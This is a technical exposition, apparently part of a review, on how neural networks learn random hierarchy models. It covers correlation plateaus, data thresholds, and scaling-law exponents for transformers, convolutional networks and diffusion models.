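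The height of the first plateau is easy to work out when $s=2$. Of the 1,024 possible values of the last pair, the grammar allows 256, each with a probability of about 1/256. If tokens 7 and 8 were independent, every pair would have a probability of about 1/1,024. A quarter of the entries therefore exceed independence by 3/1,024, and the rest fall short of it by 1/1,024. The root mean square is $\sqrt{3}/1{,}024$, or about 0.0017. The same calculation with symbols gives a mean square of

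$$\frac{f(1-f)}{(mv)^2} = \frac{1-f}{v^3 m}.$$

Each further level weakens the correlation by averaging. In the running example, about 8 of the 256 bottom-level rules put a given symbol in the second place of a pair. These rules mostly belong to different parents, and each parent has its own correlation with the far side of the tree. The correlation of token 6 is the average of about $m=8$ such numbers with random signs, so it is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. The same thing happens on the branch that leads down to token 8. One more level therefore divides the correlation by $\sqrt m \times \sqrt m = m$, which gives

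$$\tilde C_k \simeq \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3 m^{2k-1}}}.$$

The exponent $2k-1$ is the number of rules on the path between the two tokens. The path has $2k$ links, but the top two belong to the same rule. Cagnetta and Wyart accounted for dependencies between rules when deriving the formula, showed that it becomes exact for large $v$ and $m$, and found that it matched correlations measured on generated sequences. When $f=1$, every string is equally likely, so the correlations vanish.

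Because $k$ grows with the logarithm of the distance $t$, dividing the correlation by a constant at each level makes it decay as a power law in $t$. Roughly, $\tilde C(t) \sim t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta = \ln m/\ln s$, which is 3 in the running example.

### The effective context window

A learner has to estimate these correlations from $P$ training sequences. A given pair of values occurs about $P/v^2$ times at a given distance. As in the classification argument, the count varies by about its square root, and dividing by $P$ gives a sampling noise of

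$$\frac{1}{P}\sqrt{\frac{P}{v^2}} = (v^2P)^{-1/2}.$$

A correlation function measured from a finite sample falls in steps with distance, as the true one does, until it reaches the level of sampling noise and flattens. Beyond that distance, real dependence between tokens can't be distinguished from chance in that sample.

Correlations at level $k$ emerge from the noise when $\tilde C_k^2 = 1/(v^2P)$. Substituting the plateau value gives

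$$P_k = \frac{1}{v^2\tilde C_k^2} = \frac{v\,m^{2k-1}}{1-f}.$$

(Cagnetta and Wyart print the middle expression without the square on the correlation, but their final formula is the same.) Apart from the factor $1-f$, the threshold is the number of choices that determine the two tokens. There are $v$ choices for the common ancestor, $m$ for its rule, and $m^2$ for each level below it, because both branches need a rule.

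| Level $k$ | Tokens at this level | Correlation $\tilde C_k$ | Relative to independence | Threshold $P_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | $1.7\times10^{-3}$ | 173% | 341 |
| 2 | 5, 6 | $2.1\times10^{-4}$ | 22% | 21,845 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | 2.7% | 1.4 million |

The fourth column compares the correlation with 1/1,024, the joint probability of two independent tokens.

With 10,000 training sequences, only token 7 has a detectable correlation with token 8. With 100,000 sequences, tokens 5 and 6 do too. Tokens 1 to 4 have no detectable correlation with token 8 until the training set has well over a million sequences, even though they are always in the network's input. Cagnetta and Wyart therefore say that a finite training set acts as an effective context window. The window's length grows with the training set size $P$ as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$, which is $P^{1/6}$ here, so doubling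 the window takes 64 times as much data.

This conclusion assumes that a network learns a rule when the training data are sufficient to detect the rule's effect on correlations, as Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) state in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. A learner that used other statistics could have a different window.

### From correlations to latent variables

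A network can use token 7 directly by memorising which tokens follow which, because there are only $mv = 256$ possible last pairs and no latent variable would summarise the context better. To use tokens 5 and 6 efficiently, the network needs the symbol above them.

The hand-worked grammar with the tokens a, b and c shows how correlations reveal that symbol. Its sequences have four tokens, and its rules fix how probable each last token is, given the first pair:

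| First pair | Last token a | Last token b | Last token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab or cc (both from P) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| ba or ac (both from Q) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| bb or ca (both from R) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last token now plays the role that the class label played in classification. Synonyms again have the same row, so a learner can group the pairs in the same way. A single token is less informative than a pair. If the second token is b, the pair is ab or bb, and averaging the rows for P and R gives 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, which is closer to uniform than either row.

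Cagnetta and Wyart's argument builds the whole tree from this observation:

1. Tuples with the same parent have the same correlations with the target, for the same reason that synonyms have the same class profile.
2. Tuples with different parents almost always have different correlations, so a learner can group the tuples once the sampling noise is small enough. Using whole tuples instead of single tokens leaves the threshold unchanged, because it reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor of $\sqrt m$. For tokens 5 and 6 the threshold is $P_2$. There are $256\times32 = 8{,}192$ combinations of a pair and a last token, so with 21,845 sequences each occurs about 2.7 times. The sampling error is then about 61%, the same as the typical deviation from independence.
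3. The groups act as level-1 latents. The learner can replace each tuple with its group and lose nothing that bears on the target.
4. Latents correlate more strongly with the target than tokens do, because they are closer to it on the tree. Each level climbed removes one rule from the path and so strengthens the correlation by $\sqrt m$. Among the first four positions, a token typically deviates from independence by 2.7%, a level-1 latent by 7.7%, and the level-2 latent by 22%.
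5. The learner now treats tuples of level-1 latents as it treated tuples of tokens, and groups them into level-2 latents. It repeats this until it reaches the top of the detectable part of the tree.

As in classification, the bottom level takes the most data within a given stretch of text. Grouping the token pairs in the first half of the sequence takes 1.4 million examples, and finding the level-2 symbol above them then takes only $v m^4/(1-f)$, or about 175,000. The learner therefore gains one hidden variable at $P_2$, the symbol above tokens 5 and 6. It gains three at $P_3$, the two level-1 symbols above tokens 1 to 4 and their common parent.

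This assumes that the learner has to find the level-1 symbols separately in each part of the sequence. A convolutional network shares weights, so it can reuse what it has learned near the target. This gives it a different exponent, as the next section explains.

*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* proves that the grouping step works for an explicit clustering algorithm. The algorithm records, for each tuple, how often each symbol appears in a neighbouring tuple, and then groups tuples with similar records. It recovers the level-1 latents from $v m^3/(1-f)$ examples, up to a constant and logarithmic factors, which is the same scale as $P_2$. The theorem requires that $f<1$, that the allowed tuples are about equally common, and that the records for different parents are far enough apart.

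The proof in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* concerns networks trained on root labels. No comparable theorem covers networks trained by gradient descent to predict the last token, which Cagnetta and Wyart list as a gap in their theory. The claim that these networks do something equivalent to grouping rests on experiments.

### Counting strings instead

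A learner could also ignore the tree and use an n-gram model, which counts how often each string of $n$ tokens occurs and predicts the last token from the $n-1$ before it. To use the whole span of the target's level-$k$ ancestor, the model has to count strings of $s^k$ tokens. There are $v\,m^{(s^k-1)/(s-1)}$ such strings, by the same formula as for whole sequences. This number grows exponentially with the context length, whereas $P_k$ grows only as a power of that length.

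A learner that already knew the latents would need far fewer examples than either. It would need to track only $s-1$ symbols per level, and these occur with the last token in only $v m^k$ combinations.

| Step $k$ | Context used | Strings to count | Threshold $P_k$ | Combinations if latents were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 token | 256 | 341 | 256 |
| 2 | 3 tokens | 16,384 | 21,845 | 2,048 |
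| 3 | 7 tokens | $6.7\times10^7$ | $1.4\times10^6$ | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 tokens | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $8.9\times10^7$ | 131,072 |

The last two columns show that most of the data goes into finding the latents. Using them afterwards is cheap.

At $k=2$, counting takes about as many examples as grouping. When $s=2$, this is true for any $m$ because both numbers grow as $v m^3$. The second step in the running example therefore can't show whether a network has found the latent above tokens 5 and 6 or has memorised four-token strings. The third step can distinguish grouping from memorisation, because a table made from 1.4 million sequences would contain only about 2% of the possible eight-token strings.

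### How far the loss falls at each step

The last token becomes easier to predict as the effective window grows. Cagnetta and Wyart estimated the improvement by counting the last token's values that are compatible with the context.

Suppose that a network uses only token 7. The true value of token 8 is always compatible. Each of the 31 other values is compatible if the pair it forms with token 7 is one of the grammar's 255 other pairs, out of 1,023 other pairs in all. The average number of compatible values is therefore

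$$\bar N_1 = 1 + 31\times\frac{255}{1{,}023} \approx 8.7.$$

Now add tokens 5 and 6. The symbol above them restricts the parent of tokens 7 and 8, and the same calculation one level up leaves about 8.7 possible parents instead of 32. These parents have about 70 rules between them, which leaves about 3.1 values for token 8. In general,

$$\bar N_k = 1 + (v-1)\,\frac{m\bar N_{k-1}-1}{v^s-1}, \qquad \bar N_0 = v.$$

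The compatible values are about equally probable, so the loss is the average logarithm of their number. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so $\ln \bar N_k$ is an upper bound, in nats, on the loss at step $k$.

| Step $k$ | Context used | Loss bound, $m=8$ | Loss bound, $m=11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 token | 2.17 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 3 tokens | 1.13 | 1.58 |
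| 3 | 7 tokens | 0.54 | 0.95 |

For large $v$ and $m$ the bound simplifies to

$$\ln\bar N_k \approx \ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{1-f} + v f^k\Big).$$

Only the second term shrinks with every step. Some uncertainty remains however deep the tree is, because even a known parent can have two rules that start with the same token. With $m=8$, the exact recurrence levels off at 1.28 compatible values, or 0.25 nats.

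### The transformer experiments

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on grammars with $L=3$, $s=2$, $v=32$ and either 8 or 11 rules per symbol. They stacked only attention layers because they found that the other usual components made no difference on these data. For each training set size, they averaged over eight independent combinations of grammar and initial weights.

The test loss fell in steps as the training set grew, with drops near the predicted thresholds and losses between them close to the bounds. Cagnetta and Wyart reasonably call the agreement qualitative. The theory equates a typical correlation with a typical error, so it predicts the scale of each threshold but not the constant factors, and it does not predict the shape of the curve between steps. The predicted loss levels are also upper bounds. For $m=11$, the third threshold is about 7.9 million examples,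 but the largest training sets had about 4 million, so that step could not be tested in full.

As a more direct test, Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers with $m=8$ on only the last few tokens before the target. With a window of $s^k-1$ tokens, the loss went through the first $k$ steps and then stopped improving, however much data they added. The later drops in the full-length curve therefore come from using more distant tokens, since better use of nearby tokens would have produced them in the short-window networks too.

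An experiment with convolutional networks tested how the thresholds depend on $m$, using grammars with $s=3$ and $v=11$. Dividing the training set sizes by the predicted $P_1$ aligned the first drops for different values of $m$, and dividing by $P_2$ aligned the second drops. Because $s=3$, this experiment also separates grouping from counting at the second step. The number of nine-token strings grows as $v m^4$, but the second drops followed $v m^3$.

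The same appendix reports a failure of the theory. In convolutional networks, the number of examples needed for the first step grew in proportion to input length, although only the neighbouring tokens matter at that stage. The formula for $P_1$ has no such factor. Cagnetta and Wyart point out that theories of networks with one hidden layer predict this factor, since a network that depends on a few of its inputs must first learn which ones.

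In later work on scaling laws, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced the upper bounds with exact values. They used belief propagation to calculate the best possible loss for each context length, averaged over 64 grammars with $L=4$, $s=2$, $v=24$ and $m=6$. They then trained a four-layer transformer on a fresh batch of sequences at each step. Its loss moved from one of these values to the next, as the theory predicts.

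### How the steps add up to a power law

The test loss of large language models falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern called a neural scaling law. A loss that falls in steps can also follow such a law if the steps are regular enough. In a random hierarchy model, each step takes $m^2$ times as many examples as the one before, and it eventually multiplies the excess loss (the loss above its final floor) by $f$. On logarithmic axes, every step then has the same width and height, so the staircase follows a straight line.

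To find the slope, solve $P_k \sim m^{2k}$ for the step, which gives $k \approx \ln P/(2\ln m)$, and put this into $f^k$:

$$\mathcal L(P) - \mathcal L_\infty \sim f^{\,\ln P/(2\ln m)} = P^{\,\ln f/(2\ln m)}.$$

Since $f<1$, the exponent is negative. In the running example it is $\ln 0.25/(2\ln 8) = -1/3$, so 64 times as much data cuts the excess loss to a quarter. With $m=11$, the exponent is about $-0.22$. More rules per symbol slow learning because each step takes more data and rules out fewer candidates for the last token.

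The power law describes only the later steps. In earlier steps, many values of the last token are still possible, and each step divides their number by nearly $1/f$. This lowers the loss by a roughly constant amount per step, so the loss falls with the logarithm of $P$. In the running example, the bound's distance from its floor is 1.92, 0.88, 0.29 and 0.08 nats at steps 1 to 4, so it shrinks by successive factors of about 2.2, 3 and 3.7. A tree of depth 3 is therefore too shallow to fully reach the power law.

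Tests of the exponent used depth 4. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart trained transformers in the running example's setting and found that the later part of the learning curve agreed with a slope of $-1/3$. They also calculated the exact average losses at each step for 32 grammars and confirmed that these approach their floor in the same way as the bound. In their work on scaling laws, Cagnetta and colleagues varied $v$ and $m$, and the transformers' excess loss followed the slope predicted for each setting. However, four steps cover only a short stretch of a power law. A few more levels would make the test much stronger but would require far more data, since the fifth threshold in the running example is 5.7 billion sequences.

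Cagnetta and Wyart think this could explain why some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly after enough training, while the overall loss improves smoothly. In a random hierarchy model, the network learns each group of latents at its own threshold of training data, and the smooth trend is the sum of these sudden gains. Natural text has no fixed tree and its correlations decay without visible plateaus, so the steps would not appear there, but the link between the amount of data and the range of detectable correlations might still hold. Cagnetta and Wyart tested this link on Shakespeare and Wikipedia, and *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict scaling exponents. A later section covers both.

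## Why transformers and convolutional networks learn at different rates

The thresholds $P_k$ describe a learner that groups synonyms separately in each part of the sequence. But the grammar's rules are the same everywhere within a level. In the running example at depth 3, a learner that has grouped the synonyms at tokens 5 and 6 could therefore apply the same grouping to tokens 1 and 2, and to tokens 3 and 4. Whether an architecture reuses groupings automatically affects how fast its loss falls as the data grow.

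### Reusing what the nearest tuple teaches

A convolutional network's first layer applies the same weights to every pair of tokens. After about 21,800 sequences, it gives synonyms the same output at tokens 5 and 6, and therefore at every other pair, so the network has the level-1 symbols of the whole sequence. It doesn't need enough data to detect the weak correlations between the first half of the sequence and token 8.

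The network then only has to find the level-2 symbol above tokens 1 to 4 from pairs of level-1 symbols, so the third step takes about 175,000 sequences instead of 1.4 million.

Cagnetta and colleagues express the general rule through tree distance. A learner that already has a latent variable's children can infer the variable from about $v m^{r}/(1-f)$ examples, where $r$ is the variable's tree distance from the last token. With reuse, the last variable needed at step $k$ is at level $k-1$. The path from it to the last token goes one link up and $k$ links down, so $r = k+1$ and the threshold is

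$$\bar P_k = \frac{v\,m^{k+1}}{1-f}, \qquad k \ge 2.$$

Without reuse, the learner must start from level-1 symbols in the same distant stretch. The path then has $k-1$ links up and $k$ down, which gives the earlier threshold $P_k = v m^{2k-1}/(1-f)$.

| Step $k$ | Context used | Slower law, $P_k$ | Faster law, $\bar P_k$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 tokens | 21,845 | 21,845 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 tokens | 1.4 million | 175,000 | 8 |
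| 4 | 15 tokens | 89 million | 1.4 million | 64 |
| 5 | 31 tokens | 5.7 billion | 11 million | 512 |

The laws agree at step 2 because only the nearest tuple matters there. The convolutional experiments in which Cagnetta and Wyart varied $m$ measured only the first two steps, so they couldn't distinguish the laws.

From step 2 on, each further step multiplies the required data by $m$ under the faster law and by $m^2$ under the slower one. Each step still multiplies the excess loss by about $f$ once the power law has set in. Under the faster law $k \approx \ln P/\ln m$, so

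$$\mathcal L(P) - \mathcal L_\infty \sim P^{\,\ln f/\ln m},$$

compared with $P^{\,\ln f/(2\ln m)}$ under the slower law. In the running example the exponents are $-2/3$ and $-1/3$. Cutting the excess loss to a quarter therefore takes 8 times as much data under the faster law, instead of 64 times.

Reuse helps only if some tuples are closer to the target than others. In classification the target is the root, which is equally far from every tuple of tokens, so there is no easier tuple to learn from first. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) trained convolutional networks and transformers to name the root in grammars where a symbol can have two or three children. Both architectures matched the same predicted sample complexity, which fits this explanation.

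### Measuring the two exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the two laws on last-token prediction with $L = 4$ and $s = 2$. Their convolutional networks had the same shape as the tree. Their transformers had four attention layers, each with 16 heads (attention operations that run in parallel), and no other processing between the layers. They trained both kinds of network online, with a fresh batch of 128 sequences at every step, so the number of examples was proportional to the number of steps.

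Across several values of $v$ and $m$, the transformers followed the slower law described in the previous section, while the convolutional networks' excess loss fell with the exponent $\ln f/\ln m$. Cagnetta and colleagues didn't fit either exponent to the curves, so the agreement across several grammars is good evidence for both laws.

The choice of optimiser confounded the comparison. The convolutional networks were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, while the transformers used Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore also trained a transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent, at $v = 16$ and $m = 4$. It learned later than the Adam version, but multiplying the number of steps by a constant made the two curves overlap. The optimiser shifted the curve without changing its slope, so it can't explain the difference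 between architectures. However, the shift shows that a curve's position depends partly on optimisation, and in online training this effect can't be separated from the effect of the amount of data.

An older result fits less well. In 2024, Cagnetta and Wyart examined the layers of depth-4 convolutional networks in the same setting and described the latent variables as emerging near the slower thresholds. But the thresholds from the two laws differ by a factor of only 4 at step 3 and 16 at step 4. The slopes measured later across several grammars are the better test because they don't depend on the constant factor in each threshold.

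### Locality or weight sharing

The convolutional networks' advantage could come from their short windows, a property called locality, or from their shared weights. Cagnetta and colleagues separated these properties with locally connected networks, which have the same windows but don't share weights between them.

At $v = 24$ and $m = 6$, the locally connected network reached the first two steps at about the same time as the convolutional one. It reached the third step noticeably later and fell further behind at the fourth. The two laws predict this pattern, with delays of a factor of 6 at step 3 and 36 at step 4. The later part of its curve overlapped with the transformer's after rescaling by a constant. With locality alone, the network therefore still followed the slower law, even though its windows matched the tree exactly.

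In simpler problems, weight sharing usually saves only a constant factor. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, solved a model in which two-layer networks learn to imitate a fixed convolutional network. The input consists of a few positions, each with many random Gaussian features. If the *n* positions are independent, a locally connected network follows exactly the same learning trajectory as a convolutional one but takes *n* times as many steps. The convolutional network is faster because it pools evidence from all the positions.

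In a random hierarchy model the saving is $m^{k-2}$, which grows with every step and so changes the learning curve's exponent. The saving comes mainly from weight sharing, not pooling. Shared weights let the network replace distant tokens with their parents, which correlate more strongly with the target, before it detects any correlation with those tokens. This requires a network that learns features. As Mori and Weber recount, Favero and colleagues found in 2021 that locality, not translation invariance, sets the exponent for convolutional kernel methods. A kernel method never builds the level-1 symbols, so it can't reuse them.

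Weight sharing isn't always an advantage. When Mori and Weber made the positions correlated, the locally connected network could learn faster than the convolutional network at the same learning rate. With learning rates tuned to the length of training, it had lower error in short runs but higher error in long ones.

The effect of architecture also depends on the task. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) studies classification in a version of the random hierarchy model with uninformative symbols scattered through the data. These symbols multiply the number of training examples needed by a factor that grows exponentially with depth for locally connected networks, but not for convolutional ones. Without them, the choice of architecture makes little difference as long as the network is deep.

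Transformers also apply the same weight matrices at every position, yet they behave like networks without weight sharing. This is probably because each position has its own learned vector, which the network adds to the token there and which helps determine where attention goes. Learning to combine token 6 with token 5 therefore doesn't automatically teach the network to combine token 2 with token 1, whereas a convolutional network is wired to make both combinations at once.

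Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the convolutional networks' advantage to the fixed tree, whose pairs always start at the same places. They suggest that attention might do better when the tree's shape varies, so these results don't imply that convolutional networks are better suited to language.

### Does the slower law apply to standard transformers?

Unlike ordinary language models, the transformers that followed the slower law have no feed-forward layers and learn to predict only the last token.

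A feed-forward layer is a small network that processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. Once attention has brought the two tokens of a pair together, this layer could in principle act as a shared synonym detector. But adding these layers made no difference in Cagnetta and Wyart's experiments, which is evidence against this explanation.

Predicting every token makes a clearer difference. Tokens 1 and 2 are far from token 8 on the tree, but they are as close to token 4 as tokens 5 and 6 are to token 8. A model that also has to predict token 4 can therefore learn the parent of tokens 1 and 2 from about 21,800 sequences, even without reuse. This doesn't work for tokens 3 and 4, because a model that reads from left to right can use their parent only to predict tokens 5 to 8, which are all on the other side of the root. To learn that parent, the model still needs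 either reuse or the weaker correlations.

Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a more standard five-layer transformer on the running example at depth 5. Like GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), it had feed-forward layers and made a prediction at every position. They trained it for four passes over $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) distinct sentences. Its final loss was within 0.033 nats per sentence of the optimum.

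The model must have completed step 5 to get that close. The two halves of a sentence depend on each other only through the top rule, which allows a quarter of the possible pairs of level-4 symbols. A model that treated the halves as independent would therefore have a gap of a little under $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats per sentence, roughly 40 times the measured gap.

The slower law predicts that step 5 requires 5.7 billion training sentences, 21 times as many as the model had. The faster law predicts 11 million, which would mean the model had 24 times as many as it needed. Cagnetta and Acevedo don't make this comparison, which is a rough calculation from two formulas that leave the constant factor unspecified. The second half of each sentence also provides 16 targets instead of one. If these targets gave independent evidence, the slower law's threshold could fall to about 360 million sentences,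 not far above the number the model had. The result fits the faster law better, but it comes from one grammar and one training run and doesn't rule out the slower law.

A better test varies $m$, because the two laws predict different trends whatever their constants. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart varied $m$ from 3 to 7, with $v = 16$, $s = 2$ and $L = 4$. They trained a transformer with feed-forward layers to fill in randomly masked tokens, and measured how much training it needed before a small classifier could recover the root from its activations. The learning curves lined up when they divided the number of examples by $v m^5$, the faster law's scaling at step 4. Over this range, the faster law predicts a 69-fold increase in data, and the slower law, which scales as $v m^7$, predicts a 377-fold increase (both figures leave out the factor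 $1-f$). They ran each setting only once, but the two predictions are far enough apart for the test to be informative.

Korchinski and his co-authors use the faster law for all token-level training, including next-token prediction, but their masked experiment doesn't establish that the law holds that broadly. When any token can be the target, tokens 3 and 4 help predict tokens 1 and 2, so every pair has a nearby target, and the theory gives the faster law even for a network that reuses nothing. They also cite Cagnetta and colleagues' paper in support, but in that paper only the convolutional networks followed the faster law.

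The faster law is therefore plausible but untested for a standard left-to-right transformer. One could test it directly by repeating the experiment with varying $m$ on such a model, using either every token or only the last as a target, with and without feed-forward layers in each case.

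## How the training target changes the data required

How much data a network needs depends on which tokens it has to predict. A network can also learn from root labels, noisy copies of the data or its own activations, and each requires a different amount of data.

### Counting the rules on the path

A learner groups synonyms by comparing how different tuples correlate with the target. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart) gives a general rule for how much data this takes. Each unresolved production rule on the path between the tuple and the target weakens the correlation by a factor of $\sqrt m$, as in last-token prediction, and so multiplies the number of examples needed by about $m$. Once the learner has resolved a rule, it can work with the parent symbol directly and avoids that factor. A path of $r$ unresolved rules, including the one that produced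 the tuple, therefore takes about $v m^r$ examples.

When the network is trained on root labels, the hardest tuples to learn are at the bottom, $L$ rules from the root. For $v$ classes, the amount of training data required therefore scales as $v m^L$, which is the classification law given earlier.

When the target is a masked or noised token, the bottom tuples are the easiest to learn, because the nearest tuple outside the target's own is only three rules away. The path is longer for higher-level symbols, since the target stays at the bottom. Inferring a level-$\ell$ symbol from its children involves the symbol's own rule, the common ancestor's rule and $\ell$ more rules down to the token, for a total of $\ell+2$. The highest symbols that help are at level $L-1$, which gives a data requirement of $v m^{L+1}$.

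A learner that predicts its own latents moves the target up as it goes. Once it has inferred the level-1 symbols, it predicts a level-1 symbol instead of a token, then a level-2 symbol, and so on. The path has three rules every time, so $v m^3$ examples are enough at any depth. For the running example, with $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, the three formulas give:

| Target | Examples | $L=3$ | $L=5$ | $L=10$ |
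|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root label | $v m^L$ | 16,384 | 1.0 million | 34 billion |
| Masked or noised token | $v m^{L+1}$ | 131,072 | 8.4 million | 275 billion |
| Own latents | $v m^3$ | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

At depth 5, learning from tokens takes about 8.4 million sequences and learning from latents about 16,400, a ratio of $m^{L-2} = 512$. These figures omit constants and logarithms, as well as the factor $1/(1-f)$, which would raise both by a third, to the 11 million and 21,845 of the previous section.

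Root labels seem to require less data than masked tokens, but someone has to label every sequence. Root labels also work when $f = 1$, unlike the other two targets. Korchinski and colleagues mention other researchers who trained CLAPP, a brain-inspired method whose layers learn without backpropagated errors, on grammars with $f = 1$. When those researchers added a signal indicating whether two inputs had the same root, CLAPP needed about $m^L$ examples, like ordinary supervised learning.

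### How a diffusion model learns the grammar

To train a diffusion model, a program picks a noise level and corrupts a clean sequence to that level, either by replacing tokens with random symbols or by masking them. The network then predicts the original symbol at every position from the corrupted sequence. To generate a new sequence, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the network's predictions.

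At very low noise, perhaps one token is wrong and the network has to restore it from the others, which is the masked-token problem again. In the running example at depth 5, the 31 other tokens matter only through five symbols: the neighbouring token in the same pair and one latent variable at each of levels 1 to 4. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, calculated how much data it takes to find those latents. Consider a token and a tuple of level-$(\ell-2)$ symbols whose lowest common ancestor is at level $\ell$. Their typical correlation and the sampling noise are

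$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3 m^{\ell+2}}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{v^2 m P}}.$$

They are equal at $P = v m^{\ell+1}/(1-f)$. At this point the model should begin to obey the rules that expand level-$\ell$ symbols. The lowest rules are an exception, because the network can simply memorise the $mv$ permitted tuples. Without the factor $1-f$, the running example gives:

| Level of the rules | Length of a correct block | Examples |
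|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 tokens | 256 |
| 2 | 4 tokens | 16,384 |
| 3 | 8 tokens | 131,072 |
| 4 | 16 tokens | 1.0 million |
| 5 | 32 tokens | 8.4 million |

A model trained on 50,000 sequences should therefore produce correct blocks of four tokens but often join them in ways that the grammar forbids.

To test the theory, Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again. Skip connections carry the activations of each shrinking stage to the expanding stage of the same size. The network was large enough to memorise its training set, so they ended training when its loss on held-out data stopped improving. They then used it to generate 1,024 sequences and measured the fraction that obeyed the rules at each level.

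The model learned the rules level by level as the training set grew, and the training set size at which it learned each level agreed with the predicted $m^{\ell+1}$. It learned the levels in the same order when every training step used fresh sequences. With more training data, correlations in the generated sequences extended over longer distances, and with about 100,000 examples their decay with distance matched the theory.

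Favero and colleagues also varied $m$, but only at depth 2. The number of examples needed for half of the generated sequences to obey the top rules grew as $m^3$. This is weaker evidence for the exponent $L+1$ than it looks, because the law for last-token prediction, $v m^{2L-1}$, also gives $m^3$ at depth 2. The depth-4 masked-token experiment described in the previous section is better evidence, because the number of examples needed there grew as $m^5$.

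There is also a theoretical reason to expect U-Nets to suit this task. Mei (2025), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, showed that a U-Net can closely approximate belief propagation on a tree. The shrinking half performs the upward sweep, the expanding half performs the downward sweep, and the skip connections deliver the upward messages to the points where the downward sweep uses them. Mei proved that the U-Net with the lowest training error denoises well after a number of examples that grows only as a power of the sequence length. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds this network, and it assumes that siblings are independent given their parent, whereas in a random hierarchy model a single rule determines all the children together.

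### The noise level that hides the root

Both training and the amount of noise affect how much of the tree a denoiser can recover. Sclocchi and colleagues studied the effect of noise with forward-backward experiments, which add a chosen amount of noise to a sequence, remove it and compare the result with the original. They used belief propagation as the denoiser, so the results describe a model that has learned the grammar perfectly.

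In the running example at depth 10, the tokens and low-level latents changed gradually as the noise increased. But the root almost always survived up to a threshold noise level, above which the chance of recovering it fell abruptly to that of a random guess. This drop was sharper in deeper trees.

A short calculation by Sclocchi and colleagues explains the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the upward sweep gives to the true value of each symbol at some level. The true tuple of children then has weight $q = p^s$. The other tuples share the remaining weight, $1-q$, and the grammar allows only a fraction $f$ of them. Of the allowed ones, a share $\rho = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ are synonyms of the true tuple and so still lead to the right parent. Averaged over grammars, the probability for the true parent one level up is therefore

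$$p' = \frac{q + \rho f (1-q)}{q + f(1-q)}.$$

The denominator is the total weight on allowed tuples, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose each child is wrong with a small probability $\delta$. The tuple is then wrong with probability about $s\delta$. Most wrong tuples are ungrammatical and can be ruled out, so the parent is wrong with probability about $sf\delta$. Small errors therefore shrink at each level up if $sf < 1$. In the running example $sf = 0.5$, so each level roughly halves the error probability.

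Large errors grow instead. For the running example, the formula leaves $p$ unchanged at about 0.293 and moves values on either side away from that point. Over ten levels, a value of $p = 0.35$ at the tokens rises to 0.97, while a value of 0.25 falls to 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 symbols.

Sclocchi and colleagues measured noise by $\epsilon$. The denoiser initially assigns probability $1-\epsilon$ to each token's true value and spreads the remaining $\epsilon$ evenly over all 32 symbols. On this scale, $p = 0.293$ corresponds to $\epsilon \approx 0.73$. If $sf > 1$, which here means more than 16 rules per symbol, even small errors grow at every level, and in a very deep tree any noise hides the root.

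Above the threshold, the new sequence usually has a different root but can still contain low-level parts of the original. Sclocchi and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs when they ran forward-backward experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using a diffusion model trained without the labels. About halfway through the noise schedule, the kind of object suddenly changed, but some details of the original remained as parts of the new object. In one case, the armrests of a sofa took their shape from the headlights of a car.

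One experiment compared an image classifier's activations, layer by layer, for 10,000 original images and their altered versions. The similarity between the two dropped sharply in the final layer near the halfway point, but declined smoothly in the early layers. After the drop, the early layers became the ones where the original and altered images were most similar. A convolutional network trained on a random hierarchy model showed the same reversal.

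### Tokens that change together

When a high-level latent variable changes, many of the tokens below it change at once. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) used this in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* to look for hierarchy in data whose latent variables can't be observed. They recorded which tokens changed in each forward-backward run and calculated how strongly changes at different positions were correlated. The sum of these correlations, relative to each token's correlation with itself, is roughly the size of the blocks that change together.

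At low noise only small, isolated groups change, and at high noise the old root has little influence on the new sequence. Near the threshold, changes reach latent variables at every height, so the blocks are largest. For the running example at depth 9, block size peaked at $\epsilon \approx 0.74$, close to the 0.73 given by the formula above. With masking as the noise, the peak came when about 30% of the tokens were masked.

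Text and images also showed a peak. In a masked diffusion language model on Wikipedia text, changes were correlated over the longest distance, 7 to 8 tokens, when about 60% of the tokens were masked. For ImageNet pictures, divided into a grid of 49 patches, the peak came at 60% to 70% of the noise schedule. The theory doesn't predict these positions, because nobody knows the value of $f$ for text or photographs, so the evidence is that a peak appears at intermediate noise.

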